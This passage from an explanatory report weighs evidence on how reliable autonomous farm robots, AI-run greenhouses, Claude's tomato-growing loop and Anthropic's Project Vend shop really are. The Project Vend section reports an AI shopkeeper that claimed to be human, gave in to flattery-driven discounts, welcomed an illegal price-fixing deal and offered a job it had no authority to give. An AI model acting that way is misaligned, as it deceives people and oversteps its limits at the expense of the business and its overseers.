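| Trusting relief workers or hired staff with the robot | 51.8% | 15.8% |
| Being on standby at all hours | 42.1% | 9.6% |
| Depending on hired repair services | 32.9% | 7.9% |
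| Trusting the robot to work reliably | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Alarms during waking hours | 26.3% | 0.9% |

Two-thirds of the farmers felt no stress about the robot's reliability, but two-thirds felt stress about leaving it with someone else. Even if the robot raises an alarm only once a month, the farmer has to stay within reach every night or find a substitute who knows the machine.

Most farmers still thought the robot was an improvement. Nearly all (98%) reported less physical strain than with conventional milking. Mental stress fell for 48%, rose for 32% and stayed about the same for 20%. Among farmers who had installed their robot that year, 71% reported less stress, compared with 46% of longer-term users. Newer robots may be better, or the relief may fade as the machine ages and the novelty wears off.

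*Does automatic milking influence farmers health and wellbeing?* cites an earlier survey by Wauters and Mathijs with a similar split, in which 55% of farmers reported better physical wellbeing and 41% reported better mental wellbeing. *Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms* used standard psychological scales to assess farmers on 28 Ontario farms with milking robots. Farmers under more stress tended to have more severely lame cows. Because all of the farms had robots, the results can't show whether robots affect stress.

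### Who repairs the robot

A farm can have a much worse start than averages across hundreds of farms indicate. The Oregon dairy farmer Ian Gallacher writes that the farm's first robot stopped 108 times in its first month, or about once every seven hours. Repairs and maintenance for that robot, two gates and the barn's manure scrapers cost a six-figure sum in the first year.

Finding the fault often took longer than fixing it. One robot kept stopping at random for ten days. Gallacher and the local technicians couldn't work out why, but a senior technician eventually found and fixed the cause. A farmer in Idaho told Gallacher that his farm's robot, a different brand, displays only the last error in a chain. Technicians there replaced expensive parts when the cause was a lump of curdled milk. A remote supervisor who sees only the final error message would have the same difficulty.

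Gallacher's local dealer looked after 18 robots in 2017. There are now 47 of the same kind within six hours of the farm, and the technicians are overstretched. They still come at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, but most faults need more than one visit. The need for on-site repairs can therefore limit a fleet even when each robot has its own farmer nearby. Gallacher responded by becoming a better mechanic, having the installer label every part of the second robot, and negotiating three years of round-the-clock phone support.

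Cows start to produce less milk when delays leave them unmilked. After an 18-hour power cut, Gallacher's herd needed eight days of extra work and a change of feed to recover. Robots also need more repairs as they age. Jette Nantel and Minegishi (2019), in *Robot's annual costs nearly double with age*, surveyed American dairy farmers and found that costs rose with age and varied widely between farms. Records from a robot's first few years may therefore make it look more reliable than it will be over its working life.

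### One spring in Kentucky

Driverless tractors have less than thirty years of records, but several journalists have followed Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer who planted without a driver in 2026. A kit from the Iowa company Sabanto steers his tractor and detects obstacles. A separate monitor from Precision Planting sends readings of seed depth, spacing and soil contact to his phone or tablet.

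Before the season, Pottinger hoped to check the tractor only every six hours, according to *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026). In the morning, whoever came to work from the planter's direction would check the seed level and add fuel. Pottinger would check at noon, the person closest to the tractor would check at the end of the working day, and Pottinger would check once more from home at 11 p.m.

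When an alert arrived, Pottinger could fix the problem remotely, let the planting continue, or send the tractor to an agreed place, such as beside the seed trailer, for someone to inspect. Moving the tractor means nobody has to walk across a dark field to reach it, but this works only if it can still drive.

KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency* reports that the tractor planted 840 acres of corn in ten and a half days. No-Till Farmer reports 850 acres, with the longest days lasting 20 hours. The driverless tractor averaged about 80 acres a day by KET's figures and 100 by No-Till Farmer's. Pottinger's two larger planters with drivers had covered about 70 acres a day.

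No-Till Farmer reports that the planter didn't reach the right depth at 3.5 miles per hour, so Pottinger changed gear and slowed it to 2.8. The field took an hour and a half longer, which didn't matter because the tractor worked through the night. Krueger had refused to slow down for dust because a planter was waiting behind the tractor. When no other work is waiting on the tractor, slowing down is an easy remedy for many problems.

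Krueger never left a planter alone because seed can catch in a hose and leave a thin row. The monitor also addresses this problem, since it let Pottinger see the seed spacing remotely. Pottinger checked every five minutes at first, then less often after coming to trust the text alerts. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours, while refilling the seed or fuel.

None of these three accounts gives the number of times the tractor stopped, but Pottinger's estimate that the planter covers seven acres an hour provides a rough upper limit on the time lost. At that rate, planting 840 acres takes 120 hours. Morgan describes a routine of working from 6 a.m. to midnight, which adds up to 189 hours over ten and a half days. About a third of the time therefore went to something other than planting, which would include refills, moves between fields and rain as well as breakdowns.

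People still filled the hoppers, serviced the tractor and drove the combine at harvest. The tractor also sent pictures from its four cameras and requested permission before crossing into the next field, then requested permission again before it started planting there.

The tractor cannot legally drive itself on public roads, so Pottinger gave up some land and kept fields that were easier to reach. The remaining farm forms three blocks, and moving between them requires only three or four trips by road. Buried rocks can break the discs that open the soil, so Pottinger chose to press the planter down with air bags, which give way more easily than hydraulic cylinders.

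The season is good evidence that a small farm can plant corn this way, even among creeks and hillsides. It is much weaker evidence about a night with nobody available, because Pottinger and two employees were on the farm during the day and the usual schedule ended around midnight. The 120 hours also come from one tractor in one spring.

### Tillage by other driverless tractors

Miller cites an estimate that fewer than 50 American farmers planted without a driver that spring. Sabanto supports 200 to 300 of its kits in the United States, Canada and Australia, including more than 20 at King Ranch in Texas. Many of them mow or till, where mistakes are usually easier to correct than a badly planted row.

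AGCO's OutRun kit began as a system for driverless grain carts, which a combine operator or farm manager directs from an iPad, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Ties between Canadian startup, Nebraska U lead to new tech facility*. It now handles tillage too, and AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap* describes an Illinois family that used it to chisel-plough 1,200 acres of its 3,000-acre farm in one autumn. Mark's *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (November 2026) described the kit as able to plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input.

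In *Tech at Work*, John Deere's own magazine, a farmer says that a driverless tractor let her till 1,000 acres she couldn't have covered otherwise. The acreage is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the tractor, but it is weak evidence of how well the machine handles disruptions. A tractor could stop twice or two hundred times while tilling 1,000 acres, as long as somebody kept restarting it.

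Krueger's account of Deere's system covers only one farmer's trial, but it is more informative than any of these totals because Krueger describes causes and who responded. The system stopped because of dust, jumped between lines, and once halted in mid-field without explanation.

### Burro's million hours

Burro, a Philadelphia company, makes low electric vehicles that carry fruit, tow carts and mow. In *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can’t Touch*, the company claims a fleet of more than 750 robots, over a million hours of "real-world data" and more than 200,000 miles of autonomous driving. The Robot Report and other outlets covered its new industrial model in June 2026.

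These figures imply an average speed of 0.2 miles per hour, about a fifteenth of walking pace. Burro's home page lists more than 800,000 hours of "autonomous driving", which would still mean only 0.25 miles per hour. Unless the mileage is out of date, the robots must have spent most of those hours standing still, either being loaded or waiting for work. If they averaged 2 miles per hour when moving, 200,000 miles would take about 100,000 hours, a tenth of the headline figure.

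Standing outdoors for a million hours tests batteries, seals and electronics. But most of the disruptions a carrying robot has to handle occur while it is moving, and mileage is a better measure for those. The 750 robots averaged about 270 miles each.

Vibhor Sood, Burro's co-founder and head of engineering, has written two articles about what the company learned. One, *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (The Robot Report, 2026), begins with a successful demonstration in 2018, after which the team wrongly believed it understood the problem. On working farms, the same row looked different at dawn and at noon, in dust and in mud, and temperatures ranged from below freezing to 120°F. Workers approached from unexpected directions and would not change their habits for a robot.

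*Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, September 2026) covers conditions that no simulation had predicted, including interference with sensors and greenhouses that change over time. It also covers satellite signals that bounce off nearby surfaces, which give the receiver a false distance because they arrive by a longer route.

Sood concludes that companies can solve these problems only by working in the field, where a correction learned from one robot improves all the others. This is plausible and consistent with the gap researchers have measured between simulation and reality. It also suits Sood's company, which promotes its eight years of field data as an advantage over newer rivals. The July article gives no failure rates, so readers can't check how much the robots improved. Sharing software across the fleet can also spread mistakes as quickly as corrections.

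Sood observes that customers reorganise their work around a robot within weeks of adopting it, and after that they get angry when it fails. This observation is harder to dismiss because it doesn't flatter the company. Failures then cause more disruption, even if they are no more frequent, because nobody has kept the old way of working ready.

Burro's Ryan Clifford told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that the owners of a large nursery wanted proof of reliability before they agreed to expand their robot fleet. He said a worker can pick a destination and send a robot in less than ten seconds, instead of driving a tractor for ten minutes. People at the nursery can still help a stuck robot, so such a fleet can be very useful even if it can't handle problems alone overnight.

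### Keeping a connection

Both kinds of machine rely on connectivity, and customers have mainly addressed connection problems by buying additional connectivity. Pottinger added a Starlink satellite terminal because the planter monitor needs an uninterrupted internet connection. Starlink also backs up the mobile signal that Sabanto's system normally uses for communication and position corrections. New Zealand's energy efficiency agency, EECA, describes a cherry orchard that fitted one of its Burros with better equipment for areas with patchy mobile coverage.

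These farmers could afford the extra equipment and got it to work. The records of lost connections leave out farms that never buy a driverless tractor because their fields have no signal.

### Parcels, taxis and a museum guide

Some other robots have better public records, though none works in quite the same conditions as a farm machine.

Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines still need a person's help a few times an hour. This works in a warehouse because the person is a few steps away and a dropped package can wait. A machine that needed help that often would be useless in a remote field.

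Driverless cars are closer to tractors, since they move among people and often far from their staff. Waymo's test cars in California handed over control about once every 397 hours in 2018, according to reports the state required. A tractor with that average would have a 97.5% chance of getting through a ten-hour night without a handover. But a car doesn't pull a cultivator that can clog with soil, it drives on mapped roads, and in those years the test cars had a driver on board. When Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff now step in, none would say, so the public record today is limited for fleets of their size.

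*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, analyses the characteristic failures of Lindsey, a robot that worked in a public museum for several years and travelled more than 1,300 kilometres. It focuses on failures that Lindsey could solve with help from people nearby. Burro's fleet has driven about 250 times as far, but an engineer could learn more about failure from Lindsey's record because the researchers published the failures as well as the distance.

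Like a farm robot, Lindsey worked for a long time in a place its designers didn't control. But it worked indoors on a level floor, and visitors could help it, while a robot at the far end of an orchard at night has nobody nearby to move a branch out of its way.

### What goes unrecorded

Manufacturers choose which figures to publish, and they have good reasons to report hours and acres rather than how often their machines stop. They may also share anecdotes about failures. Burk Chun of Serve Robotics told Fortune (2025) about a delivery robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat. This is an example of a novel failure, but it doesn't show how often the company's robots freeze in front of ordinary things. Research has a similar problem. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, argues that laboratory reports often include only the successful grasps.

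Surveys can leave out the worst experiences too. In the Finnish study, the robots' importers forwarded the questionnaire to their customers. A farmer who had stopped using robots would probably not have received it, and three-quarters of those who received it didn't answer. Gallacher writes that some dairies close when their robots don't meet expectations, and that lawyers advertise for farmers to join class actions against manufacturers. Those farmers would have many night alarms to report, but a survey of current users wouldn't reach them.

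Farmers also use machines where they work well. Pottinger gave up awkward land, and Deere's dealer recommends big square fields. This can make a worse machine look better. Suppose tractor A needs help once every 50 hours in easy fields and once every 5 hours in difficult ones, while tractor B needs help once every 60 hours and once every 8 hours. If each works 1,000 hours, A needs help 38 times if it spends 900 of them in easy fields, and B needs help 60 times if it spends only 600 there. A buyer who saw only the totals would choose A, even though B needs help less often in both kinds of field.

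The largest obstacle to comparison is that everyone counts something different. The following table converts four records to events per 1,000 hours.

| Record | Events per 1,000 hours | What counts as an event |
|---|---|---|
| Peiter and colleagues' milking robots | 225 | A failed milking, which may need no person |
| Gallacher's robot in its first month | 150 | The robot stops |
| Most Finnish robot farms | Under 18 | An alarm at night |
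| Waymo's test cars in 2018 | 2.5 | The car hands over control |

The highest figure is 90 times the lowest, but the Finnish farmers' definition of failure would exclude most of the failures that Peiter counted, so the gap doesn't mean that a car is 90 times as reliable as a milking robot.

The same problem arises with a single tractor. Suppose that in one ten-hour night people have to clear a hose, make three remote decisions about obstacles and refill the seed once. The maker could truthfully report 10 hours per intervention by counting only unplanned visits, 2.5 hours by also counting the remote decisions, or 2 hours by counting the refill as well.

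### A measure that buyers could compare

The most useful single figure would be unplanned interventions per 1,000 scheduled hours, with remote decisions and visits to the machine listed separately. Scheduled hours are better than hours switched on, because leaving a robot idle can't improve its rate. They are also better than hours worked, which leave out the time a broken machine spends waiting. Planned refills would go in a separate column, since a farmer can arrange them around sleep.

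*Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System* used a suitably strict definition of success, counting a milking only if the robot completed the whole cycle without human intervention. Three trained observers watched the stalls, so the result didn't depend on the robots' own records. But they watched for seven days from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., when a farmer least needs the robot to work unattended. A manufacturer could apply the same definition at all hours by combining the robot's log with the farmer's record of visits.

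Alongside this figure, the maker would need to report the median restart time and the longest tenth of restart times, because Gallacher's ten-day search for a fault would hardly change an average of hundreds of short stops. It would also need to count faults that people discovered later, such as missed infections or unplanted rows. Otherwise, a machine that called for help less often could score better even if it missed more faults. The maker would have to include every machine it sold, even those that customers returned, and give separate results for easy and difficult conditions.

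Makers already hold much of this information, since a driverless machine usually logs its stops and sends alerts through the company's software. O'Shei describes a project outside farming that may provide an example of fuller disclosure. RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face, offers more than 100 robots in 140 test environments. The plan is to run 10,000 hours of tests and publish every attempt, including the failures. Farm machinery makers have more to lose from publishing their failures, because a rival could quote them in a sales pitch. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every maker, as California once did with companies testing driverless cars.

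## AI systems given charge of real crops and a real shop

The machines in commercial use do jobs that a farmer has planned. In a few projects, an AI system has taken over the planning too, with real plants or real money at stake. These systems face problems that the simulated farms left out, such as a crashed controller, misleading scale readings or a customer who lies. A greenhouse competition in the Netherlands and a corn contest in Nebraska compared AI systems with other growers. The other projects each followed a single plant, crop or business without a comparison.

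### Algorithms against expert growers

In Wageningen University & Research's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition that began in 2018, each team runs a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment over the internet. The team's software receives sensor readings and sends back settings for heating, lamps, vents, carbon dioxide and irrigation. A conventional climate computer in the greenhouse applies the settings, and staff handle the plants. The main goal is to make the most profit.

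In *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*, Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) describe the first crop, cucumbers, which five teams grew for four months. The winning team produced 6% more sellable cucumbers and made 17% more profit than a group of experienced growers.

In the second competition, five teams and a group of Dutch growers raised cherry tomatoes from December 2019 to May 2020. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that all five teams made more than the growers, with between €3.19 and €6.86 per square metre compared with the growers' €3.10. The winning team harvested about as much as the growers but used 61% less heat per kilogram of tomatoes.

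The margins were uneven, and the weakest team beat the growers by only nine cents. The growers had doubled the number of stems shortly before the end of the season, which raised their labour bill and reduced their profit. Another group of growers might well have beaten some of the teams. Each strategy had only one compartment, so there is no way to separate skill from luck in the results.

People also helped run the "AI" compartments. Hemming and colleagues conclude that every team kept humans in the decision loop and none had fully autonomous control. The teams combined learned models with hand-written rules and sent the staff weekly instructions on pruning. Even so, the salt concentration of one compartment's drain water rose sharply in mid-season, probably because the control software did not account for it for a while. The results are good evidence that people with AI tools can grow tomatoes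 more profitably than people without them, but little evidence of how well AI systems would do unattended.

### Two months without access to the software

The rules became stricter in later years. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* describes the third competition, in which five teams grew lettuce, as the first truly autonomous one.

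The fourth competition is the best test of what happens when the developers can't step in. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes six algorithms that each grew one crop of dwarf tomatoes in autumn 2024. The crops were planted on 3 September. From 15 September until harvest, the teams could not reach their software and could only watch a public dashboard. If a failure put the whole crop at risk, a team could ask the organisers to intervene, at a penalty of ten cents per pot.

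All six crops were profitable, earning between 4 and 34 cents per square metre per day. The compartment labelled "Reference" ran the organisers' own algorithm, which earned 13 cents, and no growers took part for comparison. The cucumber and cherry tomato trials had compared growers with algorithms, but those algorithms had human help. The dwarf tomato trial removed most of that help, so no trial compared growers with algorithms working largely on their own.

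If every crop did as well as this one, the best result would be 45 kilograms per square metre a year, compared with about 30 in commercial greenhouses. But Maree and colleagues attribute the higher yield mainly to the denser planting that dwarf tomatoes allow.

The algorithms and the people dealt with quite different disruptions.

| Disruption | Who or what noticed | Who or what solved it |
|---|---|---|
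| Late data and lost sensor connections | The software | The software, with fallback settings |
| Irrigation stopped completely in Trigger's compartment | People | People overruled the algorithm |
| Trigger's software misjudged the colour of the fruit | People | The team brought the harvest forward |
| Whiteflies appeared in Tomatonuts' compartment | People | The team brought the harvest forward by about ten days |
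| Equipment needed maintenance | Staff on site, or people checking the data | Staff |

Some algorithms sent the climate computer several days of settings in advance, so the greenhouse could keep running if the connection failed. This fallback works for any kind of connection failure because the software doesn't have to find the cause.

Trigger's irrigation failure was harder to detect. The algorithm scheduled watering based on the weight of some of the pots. As the plants grew, staff spaced them further apart, which changed how many pots stood on the scale. The staff had instructions for each spacing, but the change still disrupted the algorithm, and it stopped watering. If more pots stand on a scale than the software expects, for example, it can count their weight as water. The scale itself may have been working correctly. A runtime monitor that raised an alarm whenever the plants went a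 day without water would have caught the problem without having to model the scale.

Trigger would probably have lost its crop without the intervention. One loss in six crops would fit a true loss rate from under 1% to 64%, so the trial is far too small to show how often crops would be lost.

The whitefly decision probably helped by getting the crop out sooner, a benefit the team did not have in mind. The organisers' pest experts didn't consider the insects a risk, but all six crops left the greenhouse at least five days later than was best for profit, even after the two teams had moved their dates. If Tomatonuts had waited another ten days at its average daily cost and its plants had gained no value, its profit would have fallen from 4 cents to less than 1 cent.

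More sensors would not necessarily have helped. Teams reported that a camera measuring chlorophyll fluorescence could detect plant stress, but it was not always clear how the algorithm should respond.

The most profitable strategy also made more work for the staff. A team called IDEAS earned almost twice as much as the runner-up by keeping its plants crowded until 20 October. By then the plants had grown into each other and the staff had trouble separating them, a job that would probably have been even harder for a robot. The profit formula deducted a fixed amount for each change of spacing, regardless of difficulty.

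The teams were locked out, but staff regularly inspected the greenhouse, repaired equipment and decided what to do about pests. Maree and colleagues write that a fully autonomous greenhouse would have to build such checks into its control system, but they do not settle how an algorithm should prepare for clogged irrigation or disease. Wageningen University & Research planned a fifth competition for 2026.

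### ChatGPT-4o in a corn contest

Nebraska farmers can test their management skills in Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), a contest in which each entrant makes the decisions for small plots on the same site. In 2024, a university research group entered OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in the sprinkler-irrigated corn contest at North Platte. The model chose the seed and decided when to kill the cover crop. During the season, it also made decisions about irrigation and the fertiliser and pesticide applied with the irrigation water.

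The researchers gave the AI system soil tests, weather and soil moisture data, and records of decisions from earlier contests. They also forwarded the contest manager's emails asking for each decision.

ChatGPT-4o's corn ranked 8th of 31 for yield and 13th for agronomic efficiency. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the yield was significantly higher than the farmers' average. The plot used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and other entrants made more profit. Simple decisions about when to sell the grain held back the plot's profit, but ChatGPT-4o did not make them.

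The model may have wasted water partly because it lacked data on irrigation costs, much as a simulated manager in *CROPS* overused nitrogen when it was free. The model also struggled without real-time forecasts or information on how conditions varied across the field.

The researchers occasionally adjusted the model's recommendations when they had information that the model lacked. These changes may have been trivial, or they may have prevented a serious mistake. The eighth-place result therefore reflects both the model's recommendations and the researchers' changes. A fairer test of the model would include a second plot where the researchers followed every recommendation unchanged.

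Disruptions played little part in the contest. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes no breakdown that ChatGPT-4o detected or fixed by itself, and the set-up gave it little chance to do so. If a sprinkler had failed on a Saturday, the model would have had no data showing it until somebody sent new soil readings. The contest mostly tested ordinary farm decisions, and the model did well on those.

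ChatGPT-4o is also several generations older than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that managed Kaushik's simulated wheat. A newer model would probably make better use of the same data, but it would still have to wait for the email. Nipuna Chamara, the study's lead author, has continued to use AI as an adviser and won a category of the 2025 contest with its help, according to *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026).

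### One tomato plant for 100 days

Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, gave Anthropic's Claude much more direct control. From 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026, Claude ran an indoor grow tent containing a tomato plant named Sol. DeVido made it a rule not to water the plant or switch on its light himself, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, an unofficial compilation of material about the project.

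The control loop had five steps.

1. A program woke Claude every 15 to 30 minutes, the interval given in HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement*.
2. Claude read the air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and the difference between leaf and air temperature. It also looked at the plant through a camera.
3. It chose which of six devices to run: a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a humidifier and a water pump.
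4. It called a "sleep" tool, set the time until the next check and wrote a summary of what it had seen and done.
5. The program deleted the rest of that cycle and kept the summary for later cycles.

DeVido, writing as @d33v33d0, explains the sleep tool in *CLAUDE + SOL*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a complete record of the readings and decisions would have exceeded that limit within days. At one check every half hour, 100 days contain 4,800 cycles. At 500 words per cycle, the record would reach 2.4 million words, and even 30-word summaries would total 144,000 words.

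Claude loses any information it leaves out of its summaries. If the pump delivers slightly less water each week but every summary records only "watered, soil moisture normal", Claude will have no record of the decline until the pump fails. A fault would also go without a response for longer than usual during the periodic two-hour sleeps mentioned in the compilation.

dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant* shows a typical small decision, in which Claude compared two soil probes and gave the plant 200 millilitres of water. Daily water use rose from about 1,200 millilitres early on to 2,200 on the last day, so a timer set to the early amount would have supplied only 55% of what Claude gave at the end. A cheap switch that starts the pump when the soil dries out would also have adapted to the increase. The plant produced six to eight ripe tomatoes.

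### The crash and the rescue

About a month into the project, every device in the tent switched off. *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), Anthropic's notice of DeVido's conference talk, dates the crash to day 30, while the unofficial compilation dates it to day 34. According to the compilation, the cause was a recursion error in the Arduino, a small circuit board that controls hardware. A program with this error keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. One fault cut off the plant's light, heat and moving air together, which makes this a common-cause failure.

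When Claude came back online, it was the middle of the day and the plant was wilting in the dark. Claude switched on the light, heat mat and fan, gave emergency water and watched on camera as the leaves recovered. At the end of the project, Claude wrote that the plant had spent 14 hours in darkness and that Claude had 13 minutes to save it. The 14 hours probably refer to the whole outage and the 13 minutes to the rescue. A 14-hour outage would span 28 half-hourly checks.

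HortiDaily credits the AI system with detecting the failure and quickly restoring the equipment. That is fair for the last part of the episode, when Claude recognised an unusual situation and chose sensible steps in a sensible order. But Claude could not respond while it was offline, and it is unclear what brought it back. The talk notice mentions a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery", a background program separate from Claude. This program may have restarted the main loop, as a watchdog timer would, or DeVido may have added it only after the crash.

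| Part of the crash | Who or what dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The controller failed | Unclear; possibly the guardian program or a person |
| Every device was off | Claude noticed after coming back online and switched devices on |
| The plant was wilting | Claude noticed and watered it |

The guardian was a kind of safety net, and probably a wise one, although DeVido writes that the plant had "No human backup. No safety net." The plant's toughness also helped, because a tomato in damp soil can survive far longer without light than animals in a hot, closed barn can without fans.

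### What one plant can show

Sol's tomatoes are a single success, but they are enough to show that a general language model can repeat the same loop for more than three months without losing track of its task, which had been reasonable to doubt. The case also revealed a weakness, the shared controller, which can be removed in the next system.

This trial can't show how often such a system would fail, because one crash in 100 days is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 18 days to one every eleven years. It also can't show that Claude did better than a timer and a moisture switch, because no second plant was grown with those controls. Sol grew in a tent, sheltered from wind, most pests and uneven soil.

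Famous cases are also a biased sample, because few people follow a project in which the AI system kills the plant early. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that fans of Sol created a cryptocurrency with a market value of $1 million, which pays for DeVido's further work. This funding gives him a reason to present the project favorably, though outsiders could follow the readings on a live dashboard as the plant grew.

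DeVido's company, AutonCorp, now has eight growing pods in the field and plans to run the same experiment in several at once. Having Claude manage four of them and simple switches manage the other four would be more informative than another 100 days with one plant. DeVido could also unplug a pump in each pod and record how long the system took to respond. Newer versions of Claude have replaced those available that winter, so the new pods may also perform differently because of the model.

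### Corn through contractors

The Proof of Corn project began in January 2026 with the aim of having Claude manage a corn crop by instructing contractors. A person with a computer and a bank account can get corn grown by sending the right emails and payments, so software with the same access might be able to do it.

Critics objected early on that a person was doing much of the managing. The project's organiser was researching suppliers with Claude's help and presumably decided when to ask it about planting in Iowa. Answering a well-defined question is much easier than noticing that it needs to be asked. If a contractor fails to turn up, for example, someone has to notice that the field is still empty before asking Claude what to do.

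It is unclear what was planted, what went wrong during the season, who fixed it, or whether anybody sold the crop, so the project provides no evidence yet of how an AI manager handles disruptions. A useful record would show who started each exchange, what Claude ordered, what the contractors did, and when a person overruled Claude.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the fullest public record of an AI manager's mistakes. It describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built the system and restocked the shop. A farm manager also orders supplies, pays for work and deals with people whose claims may be false,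 so many of the shop's problems could arise on a farm.

The instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend* told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could take notes, search the web, talk to customers on the office's messaging system and change prices.

The shop lost money because Claudius gave discounts too readily and sold goods below cost, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports. Employees persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. AgFunderNews' *Anthropic's Project Vend proves AI autonomy is still a ways off* lists a tendency to please people, a lack of structured memory and a poor sense of time among the weaknesses behind these failures. An AI farm manager with the same weaknesses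 might overpay contractors who complain.

### What changed in the second phase

The December 2025 instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop as Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare, but the shop still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

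One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. It had to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A farm would write similar checks for an AI manager, such as confirming that a chemical is in stock before booking a sprayer.

Anthropic also added an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and giveaways halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that Cash was the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Kaushik's wheat managers could have the same weakness, because one copy of a model reviews another's decisions. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, partly because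 it had a separate job.

The worst remaining problems came from situations that no procedure covered.

| Disruption | What the AI agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| An employee proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids | Both agents welcomed the deal | A colleague mentioned the law, and Cash cancelled |
| An employee reported thefts | Claudius wanted to message the unidentified thieves, then offered the employee a security job below the minimum wage | A colleague told Claudius that it could not hire anyone |
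| An employee claimed many votes in a contest to name the CEO | Claudius accepted the claim and declared another employee the actual CEO | The project's overseers took back control |
| Claudius and Cash sent each other ecstatic messages all night | Neither stopped | Anthropic rewrote their instructions |

In the onion and theft cases, the agents responded quickly but did not recognise that the problems were beyond their ability. A tractor can stop for any unknown object without understanding what it is, but an AI manager has no equally simple test for an unfamiliar contract, because an illegal offer can look much like a good one. A short call to a person was enough to solve the onion problem, since Cash cancelled the deal as soon as a colleague explained the law, but the difficulty was knowing when to make the call.

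The improvement between the phases has several possible causes. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and kept adjusting them throughout. Its employees also grew tired of asking for discounts. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from better records or fewer requests for discounts.

The employees were deliberately testing the agents' limits, which made the shop a harsher test than most farms would be. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic later let them run their own trial. The shop was easier than a farm in another respect, because canned drinks, unlike crops, don't wilt if two agents spend all night talking.

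Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful. If so, greater intelligence alone may not remove them. Newer models have since replaced all three Sonnet models, and rerunning the shop with the same tools and instructions would show how much the newer ones have improved. Anthropic's next business experiment was a marketplace instead of a third phase of the shop, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

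Even in the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Requiring approval was sensible, given that the shop had agreed to an illegal onion contract. Under the same rule, an AI farm manager could find a replacement pump at 2 a.m. but couldn't order it until someone woke up and approved the purchase.

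## Outages and accidents

The crashed controller in Sol's tent switched off six devices at once. A solar storm or a city-wide power cut can stop thousands, and it may also disable the backups or delay the people who would restart the machines. Four events left records good enough to reconstruct what happened. The machines involved ranged from tractors with drivers to driverless taxis, but each lost something that unattended farm equipment also needs.

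### A solar storm at planting time

On 10 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in 20 years reached Earth while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. Particles from the storm knocked electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and these electrons distorted satellite signals on their way down. Ground stations can normally correct for this because a station and a nearby tractor receive signals through almost the same air. During the storm, the electron density varied too sharply from place to place for many corrections to work.

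*Spatio‐Temporal Evolution of Mid‐Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors* reports that during the May 2024 solar storm, position errors in the central United States reached 70 metres one day and 10 metres the next. Seventy metres is more than seven times the width of a 12-row planter. The measurements came from almost 100 scientific receivers fixed to the ground, so any apparent movement was an error, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025). Tractor receivers use different corrections and may have been more or less accurate.

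*Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the storm affected farms. The first reports of problems came from North Dakota at about 3 p.m., and later ones came from further south. Farms lost usable guidance for roughly four hours, and some problems continued for two days. Corrections from a single radio tower seem to have failed more often than those from networks of stations or subscription satellite services, though the evidence is partly anecdotal.

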